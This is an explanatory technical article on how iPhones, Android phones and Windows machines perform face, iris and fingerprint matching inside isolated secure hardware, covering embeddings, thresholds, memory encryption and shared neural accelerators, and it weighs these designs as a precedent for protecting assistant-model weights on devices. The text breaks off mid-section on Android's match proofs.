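# Face and fingerprint matching in secure hardware as a precedent for protecting AI models

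## What does it mean to match a face or a fingerprint inside secure hardware?

Biometric unlocking lets a person open a phone, tablet or computer with a face, an iris or a finger instead of a passcode. On iPhones and many Android phones, the recognition happens on the device, in a part of the hardware that the phone's own operating system cannot read.

When the owner lifts an iPhone with Face ID, Apple's face recognition system, the front camera system searches for a face. Once it finds one and detects that the eyes are open and directed at the device, it projects thousands of infrared dots to make a depth map and also captures a flat infrared image. It digitally signs this data and sends it to the Secure Enclave, Apple's separate security processor with its own operating system and protected memory. There, a neural network turns the images into numbers, and software compares them with the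 numbers the phone stored when the owner set up Face ID. If the two sets are close enough, the phone unlocks. *Biometric security*, a page of Apple's published security guide, describes this sequence and says that people unlock their devices "often more than a hundred times a day".

The matcher is the program that checks whether a new scan belongs to an enrolled person. It often includes a neural network, whose weights are the learned numbers that, together with the network's structure, determine what it computes. Apple has shipped such a network behind a hardware boundary since the iPhone X in 2017, so running a machine-learned model in isolated hardware on a consumer device is now ordinary.

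That makes it a possible precedent for a newer problem, keeping assistant models from being copied. An assistant model is a general-purpose language or multimodal model that answers open-ended requests. If it runs on a customer's device, its weights are on that device too, and anyone who copies them has the model. Whether phone hardware could prevent this depends on what it protects today and against whom.

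### What the hardware separates

The ordinary operating system is iOS, Android or Windows, including its kernel (the central program that controls memory and devices) and the apps that run on it. It contains a lot of code, and attackers regularly find flaws in it. Designers of secure hardware therefore assume that an attacker may already control the kernel, and that the face or fingerprint data must stay out of reach even then.

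A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a chip whose code and memory the ordinary operating system cannot read or change. GlobalPlatform, the industry association that writes TEE standards, places this area on the device's main processor in its *Introduction to Trusted Execution Environments* (2018). The standards separate the programs inside a TEE from the ordinary operating system and from one another, so a fingerprint matcher and a payment program can share a TEE without either reading the other's data. A TEE can also control sensors directly, which matters for biometrics because malicious software could otherwise copy or replace a scan before it reached the protected area. GlobalPlatform estimated that devices worldwide contained 5 billion processors with a TEE at the end of 2017.

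Most Android TEEs use TrustZone, an Arm processor feature that divides one chip into an ordinary side and a secure side. The same processor core can serve both sides in turn. Apple gives its secure side, the Secure Enclave, its own core. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, this helps prevent side-channel attacks, in which malicious software learns secrets from indirect traces, such as timing, of another program's work on the same core. The Secure Enclave is still on the iPhone's main chip, and it uses a reserved region of the phone's ordinary memory, which it encrypts.

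Both designs have limits. GlobalPlatform's security requirements for TEEs concentrate on weaknesses open to widespread attack by software, so they are not mainly aimed at a well-equipped laboratory that has the phone in hand. The isolation also holds only if all the trusted code is free of exploitable faults. And it protects the match but not the data that the match unlocks, since the owner's photos and messages still pass through the ordinary operating system once the phone is open.

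### From scan to decision

During enrolment, the owner shows their face from several angles or touches the sensor repeatedly, and the matcher turns these scans into a stored template. Each later unlock repeats most of this process with a new scan, which the matcher compares with the template.

The first step is **capture**, in which a camera, iris scanner or fingerprint sensor records the person and passes the result to the secure hardware. The link between the sensor and the secure hardware also needs protection. In an iPhone with a built-in fingerprint reader, the main processor forwards the scan to the Secure Enclave but cannot read it, because the scan is encrypted. The sensor and the Secure Enclave derive the encryption keys from a secret that the factory installed in that pair alone.

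The **spoof check**, which is separate from recognition, looks for photographs, masks and artificial fingers. A good mask of the owner resembles the owner, so measuring resemblance alone gives no basis for rejecting it. Apple's *Facial matching security* describes an additional neural network that the company trained to spot and resist spoofing. The page does not say which network runs first, and a designer could choose either order.

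Next, the network turns the scan into an **embedding**, a list of numbers that is similar for scans of the same person. Developers train the network on many pictures of many people, adjusting its weights until two pictures of the same face produce similar lists and pictures of different faces produce dissimilar ones. The network can then handle faces that weren't in its training data, so enrolling a new owner means storing a new template, without changing the weights. Apple says it developed its face networks with over a billion images. It calls their output a "mathematical representation", which is consistent with an embedding, but it doesn't publish the length of the list or the rule for comparing two lists.

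For the **comparison**, a common choice in the open literature is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems* (2025), a paper on protecting the biometric records of aid recipients, names cosine distance as the typical measure for fixed-size templates from neural networks. For two lists of numbers *a* and *b*, the similarity is

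cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products, and |a| is the length of *a* as an arrow in space. If both arrows have length 1, the division drops out.

Real embeddings have far more entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the enrolled template is (0.6, 0.8, 0). A new scan, probe A, produces (0.64, 0.75, 0.17). Its similarity to the template is 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.75 + 0 × 0.17, or about 0.98. Probe B produces (0.8, 0.36, 0.48), and the same calculation gives 0.77. Probe A is about 10 degrees from the template, and probe B is about 40.

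The matcher compares each similarity score with a **threshold**. With a threshold of 0.9, it accepts A and rejects B. Only this result, the **match decision**, needs to leave the secure hardware. According to 9to5Mac, a trade publication, iOS requests verification of the user from Apple's Secure Enclave and receives only a yes or a no. Withholding the similarity score also hinders impostors, who might otherwise alter a fake face little by little and keep each change that raised the score. A rejection without a score gives them almost no guidance.

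### Where to put the threshold

No threshold separates owners from strangers perfectly, because the owner's scan is sometimes poor and a stranger's is sometimes similar to the owner's. Suppose five scans of the owner score 0.98, 0.97, 0.94, 0.91 and 0.86, and five strangers score 0.92, 0.77, 0.61, 0.40 and 0.15. These numbers are invented, but real scores overlap in the same way.

| Threshold | Strangers wrongly accepted | Owner's scans wrongly rejected |
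|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.90 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.95 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The middle column gives the false accept rate, the share of attempts by other people that the matcher wrongly accepts. The right-hand column gives the false reject rate. Raising the threshold lowers the first and raises the second, and only a better matcher or sensor can lower both. At a threshold of 0.90, both rates are 20 percent. Researchers call this shared value the equal error rate and often use it to rank matchers, although no phone maker would choose to operate at that threshold.

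Phone makers sit much further towards the strict end. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* puts the chance that a random person could unlock a device at less than 1 in 50,000 with one enrolled fingerprint and less than 1 in 1,000,000 with one enrolled face. After five failed attempts the device demands the passcode. If *p* is the chance of a false accept on one try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one false accept in five is

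1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

which comes to about 1 in 10,000 for the finger and 1 in 200,000 for the face.

Assuming that the tries are independent overstates a stranger's chance of unlocking the device, because five presses of the same finger produce nearly the same scan, and a matcher that rejected the first will probably reject the rest. If the five tries always succeeded or failed together, the chance would stay at 1 in 50,000. It cannot exceed 1 in 10,000 however the tries depend on one another, since the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Somebody who tries five different fingers gets nearer to that ceiling than somebody who tries one finger five times. Multiplying by five may also be wrong because Apple gives the chance that "a random person in the population could unlock" the device, which reads as a figure per person and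 may already allow for repeated tries.

Extra templates raise the risk of a false match, much as extra tries do. Apple puts the chance per try at up to 1 in 10,000 with five enrolled fingers and up to 1 in 500,000 with two enrolled appearances of a face. With five fingers and five tries, the chance is at most 1 in 2,000, about the same as guessing a random four-digit code in five tries.

The rates above are for strangers picked at random. Apple warns that false matches on faces are more likely for twins, siblings who look like the user and children under 13, but gives no figures for them. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* defines a separate measure for deliberate fakes, the spoof acceptance rate, and cautions that the false accept rate is not enough to assess targeted attacks. Even in the strictest of Android's three classes, the spoof acceptance rate may be as high as 7 percent,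 while the listed false accept rate is 1 in 50,000. At 7 percent, at least one of five independent tries with a well-made copy of the owner's finger would succeed about 30 percent of the time, a far better chance than that of a stranger who picks up a lost phone.

Stricter matching also rejects the owner more often. Android lists a false reject rate of 10 percent alongside the false accept rate of 1 in 50,000. At that rate, a person who unlocked a phone a hundred times a day would be rejected about ten times, though trying again would usually work. If tries were independent, five rejections in a row would happen once in 100,000 sequences. Dependence between tries, which helps keep strangers out, surely makes real lockouts of owners more common than that, because a wet finger fails every time.

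### Not every matcher is known to be a neural network

Apple's documentation describes this use of a network and an embedding for face matching, and for iris matching on the Vision Pro headset. It is less clear whether Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint system, works the same way. Apple says that Touch ID analyses a scan by "subdermal ridge flow angle mapping", which records the directions of the ridges and discards the detail needed to reconstruct the print. The company's guide mentions no neural network for this. Apple (2026), the January edition of that guide, assigns the Secure Neural Engine, the accelerator that the Secure Enclave uses for face matching, to "devices with Face ID (not Touch ID)". Touch ID may still contain a learned component, but nothing published shows that it does.

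Classical fingerprint matching needs no machine learning. Software finds the minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits, and checks whether two prints have them in the same arrangement. This works well on a full print, but phone sensors measure only a few square millimetres, compared with a few square centimetres for the sensors governments use, according to *Comparison of fingerprint authentication algorithms for small imaging sensors* (2017). So small a patch may contain hardly any minutiae, which *A Method of Data Augmentation to Train a Small Area Fingerprint Recognition* (2022) gives as the reason conventional matchers perform poorly on mobile devices. Matching these small prints does not necessarily require a neural network. The 2017 paper uses three standard computer vision algorithms that compare image texture without one.

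Researchers have nonetheless built learned alternatives. Engelsma, Cao and Jain (2019), in *Learning a Fixed-Length Fingerprint Representation*, presented DeepPrint, a network that reduces a fingerprint to a 200-byte embedding. Shabrina, Li and Isshiki (2024) designed a matcher for small sensors in which two identical networks extract features from two prints, and a separate learned classifier takes those features as input.

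The most informative test comes from Guan, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Identity Verification and Pose Alignment for Partial Fingerprints*. Their network, JIPNet, takes two partial prints together. Early layers pick out local ridge features in each, later layers relate the features of one print to those of the other, and the network outputs a probability that both came from the same finger. In training it also estimates how far one print is shifted and rotated against the other, which improves its judgement of identity. The team compared it with VeriFinger, a commercial matcher based mainly on minutiae, on prints that volunteers had given on a capacitive sensor like those in phones. The results for three image sizes, in pixels, were these:

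| Image size | Equal error rate, JIPNet | Equal error rate, VeriFinger | True matches accepted, JIPNet | True matches accepted, VeriFinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 × 160 | 10% | 15% | 70% | 76% |
| 128 × 128 | 15% | 28% | 53% | 51% |
| 96 × 96 | 26% | 37% | 28% | 25% |

The last two columns are for a false accept rate of 1 in 1,000. The network has a lower equal error rate than the classical matcher at every image size. At the stricter setting, which is closer to a phone's, the classical matcher accepts more true matches on the largest images and slightly fewer on the smaller ones. Adding the two scores together worked better than using either alone, and accepted 80 percent of true matches at the largest size.

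These percentages don't show how well any phone performs, because many of the genuine pairs barely overlapped and a phone compares each touch with several enrolled ones. The test also used only 9,900 pairs from different fingers. At that size, a false accept rate of 1 in 1,000 means about ten errors, and the test is too small to show which matcher would do better at 1 in 50,000. Guan and colleagues timed their network on a desktop graphics card, so its speed inside a TEE is unknown.

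In the same test, DeepPrint accepted only 26 percent of true matches on the largest images, after the team had retrained it and substituted a different alignment step. Compact embeddings seem to lose detail needed to match tiny patches. A matcher that examines two images together keeps that detail, but the phone presumably must store the enrolled images, or something close to them, as the template. If stolen, that template would expose more sensitive data than a 200-byte embedding.

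A fingerprint system can also use a neural network for a supporting task. In *Finger Pose Estimation for Under-screen Fingerprint Sensor*, Guan, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained one to estimate how a finger lies on the glass, using the ridge image and the rough outline sensed by the touch screen, so that a matcher can align the prints. Researchers also still use classical methods. In *Toward the Whole Picture*, Guan, Feng and Zhou (2026) criticize existing pipelines for matching each touch against many separate partial templates, and propose merging successive touches into one growing map of the finger. Their working version uses classical methods to extract ridge directions and minutiae, and they leave a learned version for later. Apple describes a partly similar approach in Touch ID, where the fingerprint map expands as later touches overlap earlier ones.

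The matchers that commercial phones run are harder to identify. Biometric Update's *Precise BioMatch Mobile algorithm solution deployed in new smartphone* reports that a Chinese phone maker adopted a matcher from the Swedish company Precise Biometrics in 2017. It calls the algorithm "hybrid" and says it suits small sensors and limited memory. Biometric Update's later *Innovatrics and SmartMetric fingerprint innovations to support shrinking biometric card components* describes a matcher based on convolutional neural networks that the Slovak firm Innovatrics ran on a 100 MHz microcontroller in a smart card. The companies say it returned an answer in less than a second. In December 2025 Precise Biometrics (2025) announced a fingerprint matcher with a new neural network architecture and said it would help the company expand into smaller ultrasonic sensors for mid-range phones. The company promised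 "double-digit performance improvements" in the announcement but gave no error rates and named no phone.

Learned fingerprint matchers exist, some are small enough for very modest chips, and at least one supplier is selling them to the phone industry. But there is little public information about which phones contain them, so we can't assume, without further evidence, that a fingerprint match inside a TEE involves a neural network running behind a hardware boundary. For this reason, the precedent rests mainly on face and iris matching.

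### Three things to protect

A designer of such a system may want to protect the template, the match decision or the weights, and these need different kinds of protection. The template must stay secret because a person cannot replace their face or fingerprint if it is stolen. The decision must be protected from tampering. Others may know that a phone has accepted its owner, as long as nobody can force it to accept someone else.

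Android defines a secure biometric pipeline as one in which an attacker who controls the kernel can neither read raw biometric data nor influence the decision by feeding in synthetic data. The definition does not cover the matcher's weights. A phone could meet it even if anyone could copy its matching network. The lock would still work, although a copy might help an attacker design a better fake.

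Weights are the maker's secret, whereas a template is the device owner's, and a leak of weights reaches further than a stolen template, which exposes one person. Apple trains its face network before sale and enrolment adds only the owner's template, so phones of the same model running the same software presumably carry identical weights. Extracting them from one phone would reveal them for all. This may do limited harm, since the network is of little use except for recognising faces. With an assistant model, the weights are the product, and the maker would want to keep them secret even from the device's owner.

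Phones have protected templates and match decisions in isolated hardware for more than a decade. Does that success show that the same kind of hardware could protect an assistant model's weights?

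## How does Apple run Face ID in the Secure Enclave?

Apple's security guide outlines how Face ID runs in the Secure Enclave. Apple's patents give more detail, but they may describe things Apple never built. A few outsiders have also reverse-engineered some of the firmware and published what they found.

### Checking that the pictures are new

A Face ID attempt starts on the untrusted side, outside the Secure Enclave. The phone looks for a face when the owner raises it or taps the screen, when a notification arrives, or when an app asks for verification. Wu (2021), a security researcher at the Chinese company Ant Group, traced the next steps on an iPhone XR in the conference slides *Apple Neural Engine Internal*. A background program in iOS passes the request to a kernel driver, which sends a message to programs inside the Secure Enclave.

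*Biometric authentication techniques* (Prakash, Ballard and colleagues, 2021), a patent that Apple owns, describes a hardware filter that limits the main processor to writing messages to an inbox and reading them from an outbox. If the processor tries to access any other address inside the secure circuit, it gets an error or meaningless data.

The camera is outside the Secure Enclave, so malicious software might try to send the Enclave a recording of the owner's last successful unlock. A signature shows that the recording came from the right camera, but not that it is new. Apple therefore randomises the order in which the camera takes flat images and depth maps, and each device projects its own random pattern of dots.

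In the order check that the patent describes, the camera would take images in pairs, one under even infrared light and one under dots, in random order within each pair. The secure circuit would compare the images with the expected order and reject any that don't match. With *n* pairs there are 2ⁿ possible orders. The patent doesn't specify *n*, but five pairs would give 32 orders, so a recording would match about once in 32 attempts. Over five attempts, it would match at least once about 15 percent of the time. That is far too often for a lock that Apple rates at one in a million, so the random order can't be the only defence.

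The patent by Prakash and colleagues adds a nonce, a single-use random number that the secure circuit sends to the camera and checks for in every image of that session. The camera also signs and counts its frames, and the phone asks for a passcode if the camera's dedicated connection breaks. Apple's guide confirms the random sequence, the device's own dot pattern and the signature. It doesn't mention nonces or frame counts, but the phone needs something like them. Otherwise, a signed recording would have a fair chance of being accepted.

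It is also unclear which component chooses the order. In the patent's illustrated version, an image processor outside the secure circuit chooses it and sends it to both the camera and the secure circuit. The patent also allows the secure circuit to choose the order, while according to the guide, the camera randomises it. Unless the Secure Enclave chooses the order, the check depends on a component outside it.

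Apple's guide describes the face data as signed on its way to the Secure Enclave, but doesn't describe it as encrypted. A signature reveals tampering but doesn't stop anybody from reading the images. The patent allows for signing, encryption or both. The published record therefore leaves open whether a compromised iOS could see the infrared images in transit. The guide does describe the embedding and the template as encrypted and available only to the Secure Enclave.

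### From pictures to an unlocked phone

Inside the boundary, the Secure Neural Engine converts the images and depth maps into an embedding, and the Secure Enclave compares it with the template. Outsiders have confirmed this on at least one phone, the iPhone XR, after the decryption key for its Secure Enclave firmware leaked. According to the abstract of Wu's talk, *Apple Neural Engine Internal* (InfoconDB, 2021), the firmware contains all the Face ID software logic, including the comparison of facial features. Wu found one program that loads the network's encrypted weights from the ordinary file system and another that drives the accelerator by writing to its control registers.

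The randomised capture does not stop a good mask, because the real camera takes fresh pictures of the mask and signs them. Only the separate anti-spoofing network is left to detect it. InfoQ (2017) reported from the iPhone X launch that Apple had prepared for such attempts by working with professional mask makers and makeup artists in Hollywood. Apple's guide does not give the rate at which masks succeed. It also does not state outright that the anti-spoofing network runs in the Secure Enclave, although Wu's finding implies that it did on the XR.

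A successful match sends a yes to iOS and also unlocks file keys in the Secure Enclave. The phone encrypts the owner's files, and the Secure Enclave holds the keys for the most strongly protected ones. If Face ID is off, the Secure Enclave discards those keys when the phone locks, and the owner needs the passcode to open the files again. If Face ID is on, the Secure Enclave keeps the keys but encrypts them under another key, which it gives to its own Face ID software. A successful match releases that other key, which makes the file keys usable again, and the phone unlocks.

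An attacker who controlled iOS and forged a successful match result would therefore still lack the file keys. An app that only checks whether the match succeeded has weaker protection, because it relies on iOS to report the result. Developers can strengthen that protection by storing a secret that the Secure Enclave releases only after a match or a passcode entry.

Even after a match, the main processor doesn't handle the file keys in readable form. Dedicated wires carry a temporary key from the Secure Enclave to the AES Engine, a circuit between the flash storage and main memory. File keys reach that circuit encrypted, and it decrypts them and then the files without exposing the keys to any software. The Secure Enclave discards what Face ID needs to unlock the phone when the phone restarts, after five failed matches, and after 48 hours without an unlock, so the user must then enter the passcode.

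### How the template changes

Face ID updates its template as the owner uses it, to account for changes in appearance such as a longer beard or new glasses. After a successful match, it may keep the new embedding if the quality is good enough, and use it for a limited number of further matches before discarding it.

Face ID can also add to its enrolled data after a failed match, but only if the score was close to passing and the person enters the passcode straight away. The phone then takes another capture and adds the new embedding. It discards this embedding after a limited number of matches, or if the owner stops matching against it.

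Using the invented scores from the discussion of thresholds, suppose the phone accepts scores of 0.90 and above and counts scores from 0.80 up to 0.90 as near misses. The owner's worst scan scores 0.86 and fails, but if the owner then types the passcode, the phone captures the face again and adds the new capture to the enrolled data. If a stranger scores 0.77, the phone adds nothing, even if the stranger types the right passcode. Apple doesn't publish either threshold or say how many matches an addition lasts.

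A sibling who looks like the owner and knows the passcode could meet both conditions. The phone would then add the sibling's face to the owner's template, making it easier for the sibling to match later. This does little harm while the sibling knows the passcode. It would matter more if the owner changed the passcode to keep the sibling out, because no published rule removes the addition at that point. The owner would have to reset Face ID or wait for the addition to expire.

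If Apple replaces the network, the new one generally can't use the old template, because different networks produce embeddings that aren't comparable. The phone also can't run the enrolment pictures through the new network, because the Secure Enclave discards face images as soon as it has calculated the embedding. Biometric Update describes an Apple patent in which the phone runs the current and new networks side by side, gathers data on the accuracy, speed and security of both, and then decides whether to switch. If Apple uses such a method, the secure hardware must hold two face networks for a while.

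### Borrowing ordinary memory

The Secure Enclave's processor runs a small operating system, sepOS, at a low clock speed. Its reserved memory is part of the same DRAM that iOS and its apps use. An attacker who controls iOS may try to reach the reserved memory, and someone with laboratory equipment may tap the memory's wires, so Apple's designers have to assume that others can read and overwrite it.

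At startup, Apple's boot loader sets aside the protected region. The Secure Enclave's Boot ROM, code that nobody can alter after manufacture, creates a random key for the Memory Protection Engine, the circuit that handles the Secure Enclave's traffic with the DRAM. The main processor then supplies a copy of sepOS. The Boot ROM copies it into the protected region before checking Apple's signature, so the main processor can't swap in different code after the check. If the signature is wrong, the Secure Enclave stays disabled until the chip resets.

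From then on, the Memory Protection Engine encrypts everything that the Secure Enclave writes to the region. Apple uses the AES cipher in a mode named XEX, for "xor-encrypt-xor". In its general form, XEX turns a block of data P into

C = E_K(P ⊕ Δ) ⊕ Δ

where E_K is AES encryption with the key K, ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit (giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree), and Δ is a mask that depends on the block's address. Because of the mask, the same data at two addresses looks different in memory. Someone who copies the DRAM can't spot repeated blocks, let alone read them. The key changes at every startup, so a copy from before a restart is useless afterwards.

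Encryption alone doesn't stop an attacker from overwriting a block of memory with junk, so the engine also computes an authentication tag and stores it beside the block. The tag is a short code that depends on a secret key and the block's contents. The engine checks it on every read, and an attacker without the key can't make a valid tag for altered data. If a tag is wrong, the Secure Enclave stops accepting requests until the device restarts. An attacker who tampers with the memory can therefore disable Face ID until then, but gains nothing else.

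Encryption and the tag alone would not stop an attacker from restoring old data. Suppose the Secure Enclave kept its count of failed matches in this memory. An attacker could copy the encrypted block and its tag while the count was 0, wait until it reached 4, and restore the copy. The check would pass because both parts were genuine, and the attacker would have five more attempts. Since the A11, the first chip to run Face ID, the engine has prevented this with an anti-replay value, a one-off number that changes with every write and is used to calculate the tag.

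The anti-replay values for a whole region take up too much room to keep on the chip, so the attacker might restore an old value along with the old block and tag. The integrity tree prevents this. For example, if four blocks of memory have one anti-replay value each, one entry higher up protects the values of blocks 1 and 2, another protects those of blocks 3 and 4, and a single entry at the top protects those two entries. The top entry is stored in SRAM, a small memory inside the Secure Enclave. When the Secure Enclave writes to block 3, the engine updates the block's value, the entry above it and the top entry. An attacker who later restores the old block 3 must also restore the old entry above its value, but that entry no longer matches the top entry, which the attacker can't change because it is on the chip.

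The tree can cover a large region with few levels. If each entry covered eight below it and each block held 64 bytes, six levels would cover 16 megabytes and seven would cover 128. Apple doesn't publish the real dimensions. Each added level means more work, because the engine verifies every level up to the SRAM on a read and updates every level on a write. Apple's guide nevertheless describes the protection as strong and "without performance or software complexity tradeoffs". This is plausible for a face match, which involves little data relative to a phone's memory, but Apple publishes no measurements, and a program that reads far more memory might slow down noticeably.

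The template has to survive a restart, when the memory key disappears. Apple protects saved Face ID data with a key hierarchy that includes a random number unique to each chip, which even Apple doesn't know, so moving the storage to another phone doesn't help a thief. The Secure Enclave also uses a small storage chip on a private connection to guard against attackers restoring old data. Removing a face or resetting Face ID invalidates the earlier saved data, so an attacker who kept a copy can't bring the removed face back.

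### Two designs for the accelerator

A neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, which a slow security processor handles poorly. According to InfoQ, Apple said at the 2017 launch that the A11's neural engine was its first and that it ran Face ID's networks on the phone. Apple has since given the Secure Enclave access to an accelerator in two ways.

| | A11 to A13 chips | A14, M1 and later chips |
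|---|---|---|
| Where the Secure Neural Engine is | Inside the Secure Enclave | A secure mode of the main Neural Engine, which apps also use |
| What limits its memory access | A memory-management unit under the control of sepOS | A dedicated circuit that enforces a separate memory range |
| Memory keys | Apple describes one | A second key for data shared with the accelerator |
| Clearing between users | Apple describes none | A hardware controller resets the engine at every switch |

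In both designs, the accelerator reads weights and images through direct memory access, without going through a processor. This is faster, but the accelerator could also read things that it shouldn't. On the older chips, an input-output memory management unit between the accelerator and memory allows access only to addresses that the sepOS kernel has approved. Asahi Linux's *Progress Report* (2025), from a project that adapts Linux to Apple's chips, compares Apple's versions of this unit to a firewall. Apple uses them for many parts of the chip, such as the display controller.

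Starting with the A14 and M1, the same Neural Engine runs tasks for both the main processor and the Secure Enclave. A hardware security controller switches the engine between the two and clears its state at each switch. The second memory key separates the data that the engine needs from the rest of the Secure Enclave's memory. That data presumably includes the weights of the face network, since the engine must read them to run the network.

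The Face ID description in Apple's guide still places the Secure Neural Engine "within the Secure Enclave", which is accurate about its location only for the older chips.

Apple doesn't explain why it moved to a shared engine, but sharing removes a duplicate circuit and lets the face network benefit from each faster Neural Engine that Apple builds for apps. According to the abstract of Wu's talk on InfoconDB, apps have had access to a Neural Engine since the A12, so the A12 and A13 appear to have carried two accelerators, one for apps and one for the Secure Enclave. The Secure Enclave's accelerator would have been idle nearly all the time. Even if a person unlocked a phone a hundred times a day and each unlock kept the accelerator busy for a full second, it would run for only about 0.1 percent of the day.

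Sharing the engine with apps adds to the trusted hardware, because the controller, the reset and the switch between memory keys must all work correctly. An engine used only by the Secure Enclave never handles app data, but a shared one may run an untrusted app's model just before a face match and another just after. If the reset missed a buffer, the next app might find part of somebody's embedding in it. If a setting survived from the previous app's task, the engine might send the Secure Enclave's results to the wrong place.

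Apple gave the Secure Enclave its own processor core because sharing one can leak secrets. But it lets the Secure Enclave and the rest of the phone share an accelerator, as long as they never use it at the same time. This part of the precedent matters most for larger models, because a protected assistant would also need a powerful accelerator, and a phone maker is unlikely to want to build two.

### What reverse engineering found on the M1

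The most detailed outside account of the shared design comes from an unofficial guide to the Neural Engine by Spencer Bryngelson of the Georgia Institute of Technology. Bryngelson makes clear in *Statements* that the work is independent reverse engineering on the author's own machines, without Apple's authorisation or endorsement.

The guide's chapter *Security and isolation* describes how the M1's engine enters secure mode. The engine waits until no work is pending. A command then drains anything still in progress and disables the task queues. The firmware turns the engine off and on again, and its main loop pauses while the secure side has the engine. Afterwards the same steps run in reverse. Each side gets a newly restarted engine, so neither can read data the other left behind. Bryngelson calls this isolation in time, because the chip has one physical engine and no part of it belongs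 permanently to the secure side.

Apple's documentation supports the main points, that there is a single shared engine and that it is reset at every transition. Letting pending work finish first also makes sense, since a reset mid-task would destroy an app's results. Apple doesn't publish how the reset works, so the claim that it is a power cycle relies on Bryngelson's reading of the firmware.

That reading calls for caution. According to *Methodology*, another chapter of the guide, Bryngelson decompiled the M1 firmware, which shows what the code contains but not the values it handles when it runs. Bryngelson also worked on Macs, which don't have Face ID, so the work can't have included watching a face match. The chapter on isolation discusses secure mode mainly as protection for media such as films, while Apple describes it as protection for biometric data, but the same switch may well serve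 both.

The two accounts also leave unclear how much the security depends on the Neural Engine's firmware. Apple says a dedicated hardware controller switches and resets the engine. In Bryngelson's account, the firmware drains the queues and cycles the power. If the controller only triggers these steps in the firmware, faulty firmware could leave data behind, so the firmware must be counted as trusted code. Security depends much less on the firmware if the controller enforces the reset regardless of what the firmware does.

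Outsiders can't easily resolve this because they normally can't read the Secure Enclave's firmware. Asahi Linux's *Introduction to Apple Silicon* explains that on Macs with Apple's chips, most firmware that runs after startup is signed but readable, while the Secure Enclave's is encrypted. Bryngelson could therefore study the Neural Engine's part in the switch, but not the instructions that the Secure Enclave sends. Wu could read the Secure Enclave's firmware only because of a leaked key, and that was on a phone with the older design.

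Bryngelson also measured what information leaks between ordinary programs that share the M1's engine. A small test program took about 153 microseconds per calculation when it had the engine to itself, and about 355 when another program kept the engine busy. These delays revealed when the other program was active. In one trial, the test program used them to recover 14 bits of a 16-bit pattern that the other program sent by starting and stopping its work. The delays revealed nothing about the other program's data. In a separate test, three programs with different weights ran at once, and their results were correct in all 9,000 checks.

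These tests involved only ordinary programs, so they don't show whether an app can detect a face match in secure mode. If an app could, it would learn that somebody had tried to unlock the phone, which is rarely secret. The M5, the newer chip that Bryngelson examined, adds another layer of isolation based on what Apple calls exclaves.

### Iris and fingerprint matching

Optic ID, on the Vision Pro headset, works much like Face ID. Infrared light that varies in space and time illuminates the eye, cameras photograph the iris, and the Secure Enclave and Secure Neural Engine turn the images into an embedding. As in Face ID, a separate network checks for fakes. The main difference is that after a match, the headset tracks the eye area continuously while the person keeps it on, and relies on this tracking when the person needs to authenticate again.

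The best documented part of Touch ID is the encrypted path from the sensor. For each session, the sensor and the Secure Enclave use their shared factory secret to set up a new key, with each side contributing a random part. This key encrypts and authenticates each scan, so the main processor can delay or drop a scan but can't forge one.

The same idea works when the sensor is outside the computer, as in Apple's Mac keyboard with a fingerprint sensor. According to Apple's guide, the keyboard stores no templates and does no matching. It uses keys held in hardware to prove its identity to the Mac's Secure Enclave, then sends encrypted scans. The owner confirms a new keyboard by pressing the Mac's power button twice. A physical connection carries that signal to the Secure Enclave, so malicious software can't fake it.

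It is unclear whether fingerprint data ever passes through the Secure Neural Engine. Apple excludes Touch ID from the engine's conversion of images, but a few lines later lists Touch ID data among the data that resetting the shared engine keeps secure. Apple may have listed all its biometric systems out of habit, or the engine may do some other job for Touch ID, such as checking for fake fingers. The secure mode that Bryngelson found on the M1 doesn't settle the question. Macs with that chip offer only Touch ID, but Apple also put the chip in iPads with Face ID, so the mode may be there for Face ID.

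## How do Android phones and Windows computers isolate the match?

Apple designs the iPhone's secure hardware and matching software itself, while several companies share that work on Android phones. Google, which also makes the Pixel phones, writes Android and sets the requirements a phone must meet to count as compatible with it. A chip maker supplies the processor and usually the TEE, a specialist such as Precise Biometrics may supply the matcher, and the phone maker puts the parts together.

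The Android Open Source Project's *Authentication*, part of Google's public documentation for phone makers, divides the maker's software into two parts. A hardware service runs as an ordinary Android process and receives requests from the rest of Android. A trusted application runs in the TEE and does the sensitive work. Google specifies and tests the interface between Android and the hardware service, but each maker decides how the service communicates with the trusted application and what happens inside that application. Public documents therefore describe the rules and interfaces in detail but contain almost nothing about the matchers.

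### The path of a fingerprint

When a banking app asks for the owner's fingerprint, Android passes the request to the hardware service, which passes it to the trusted application, and the sensor starts checking for a touch.

The scan must then reach the TEE without passing through memory that Android controls. Many fingerprint sensors send their data over a Serial Peripheral Interface, a simple connection between chips. In the Android Open Source Project's *Fingerprint HIDL*, a guide to an older version of Android's fingerprint interface, Google tells device makers to let only the TEE use this connection. Apple instead lets the main processor carry the scan from a built-in Touch ID sensor, but encrypts it first.

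Google asks device makers to enforce this both in hardware and in SELinux, Android's system of access rules. Only the hardware restriction helps against an attacker who controls the kernel, because the kernel enforces SELinux.

Google's documentation is a little confusing about whether the scan passes through Android. The fingerprint guide forbids both raw images and extracted features in untrusted memory, but *Authentication* describes an Android background program that sends fingerprint "data" to the trusted application. Given the guide's rule, this data is presumably just a notice that somebody has touched the sensor.

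Inside the TEE, the maker's matcher compares the scan with the enrolled templates. Google doesn't prescribe a method, so the matcher may or may not contain a neural network. The templates can sit in the phone's ordinary storage, as long as the trusted application encrypts them and signs them with a key unique to the device. The signature also covers the file's location, the user group and the number of the finger. If someone enrolled their own finger under a second account and copied that template into the owner's folder, the trusted application would reject it because the signature wouldn't match the new location.

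An attacker might try to enrol a new finger instead. To prevent this, the trusted application creates a one-time token before each enrolment. The owner confirms the existing PIN, pattern or password, and the trusted application checks the token before it accepts the new finger.

### A message that Android can carry but not forge

After a match, the trusted application has to send proof of it to KeyMint, another program in the TEE, which protects the cryptographic keys that apps store on the phone. The banking app might use such a key to prove to the bank that the owner approved a login. Some TEEs don't let their programs communicate with each other, so Google designed the system so that Android can relay the proof, even though Android may be compromised.

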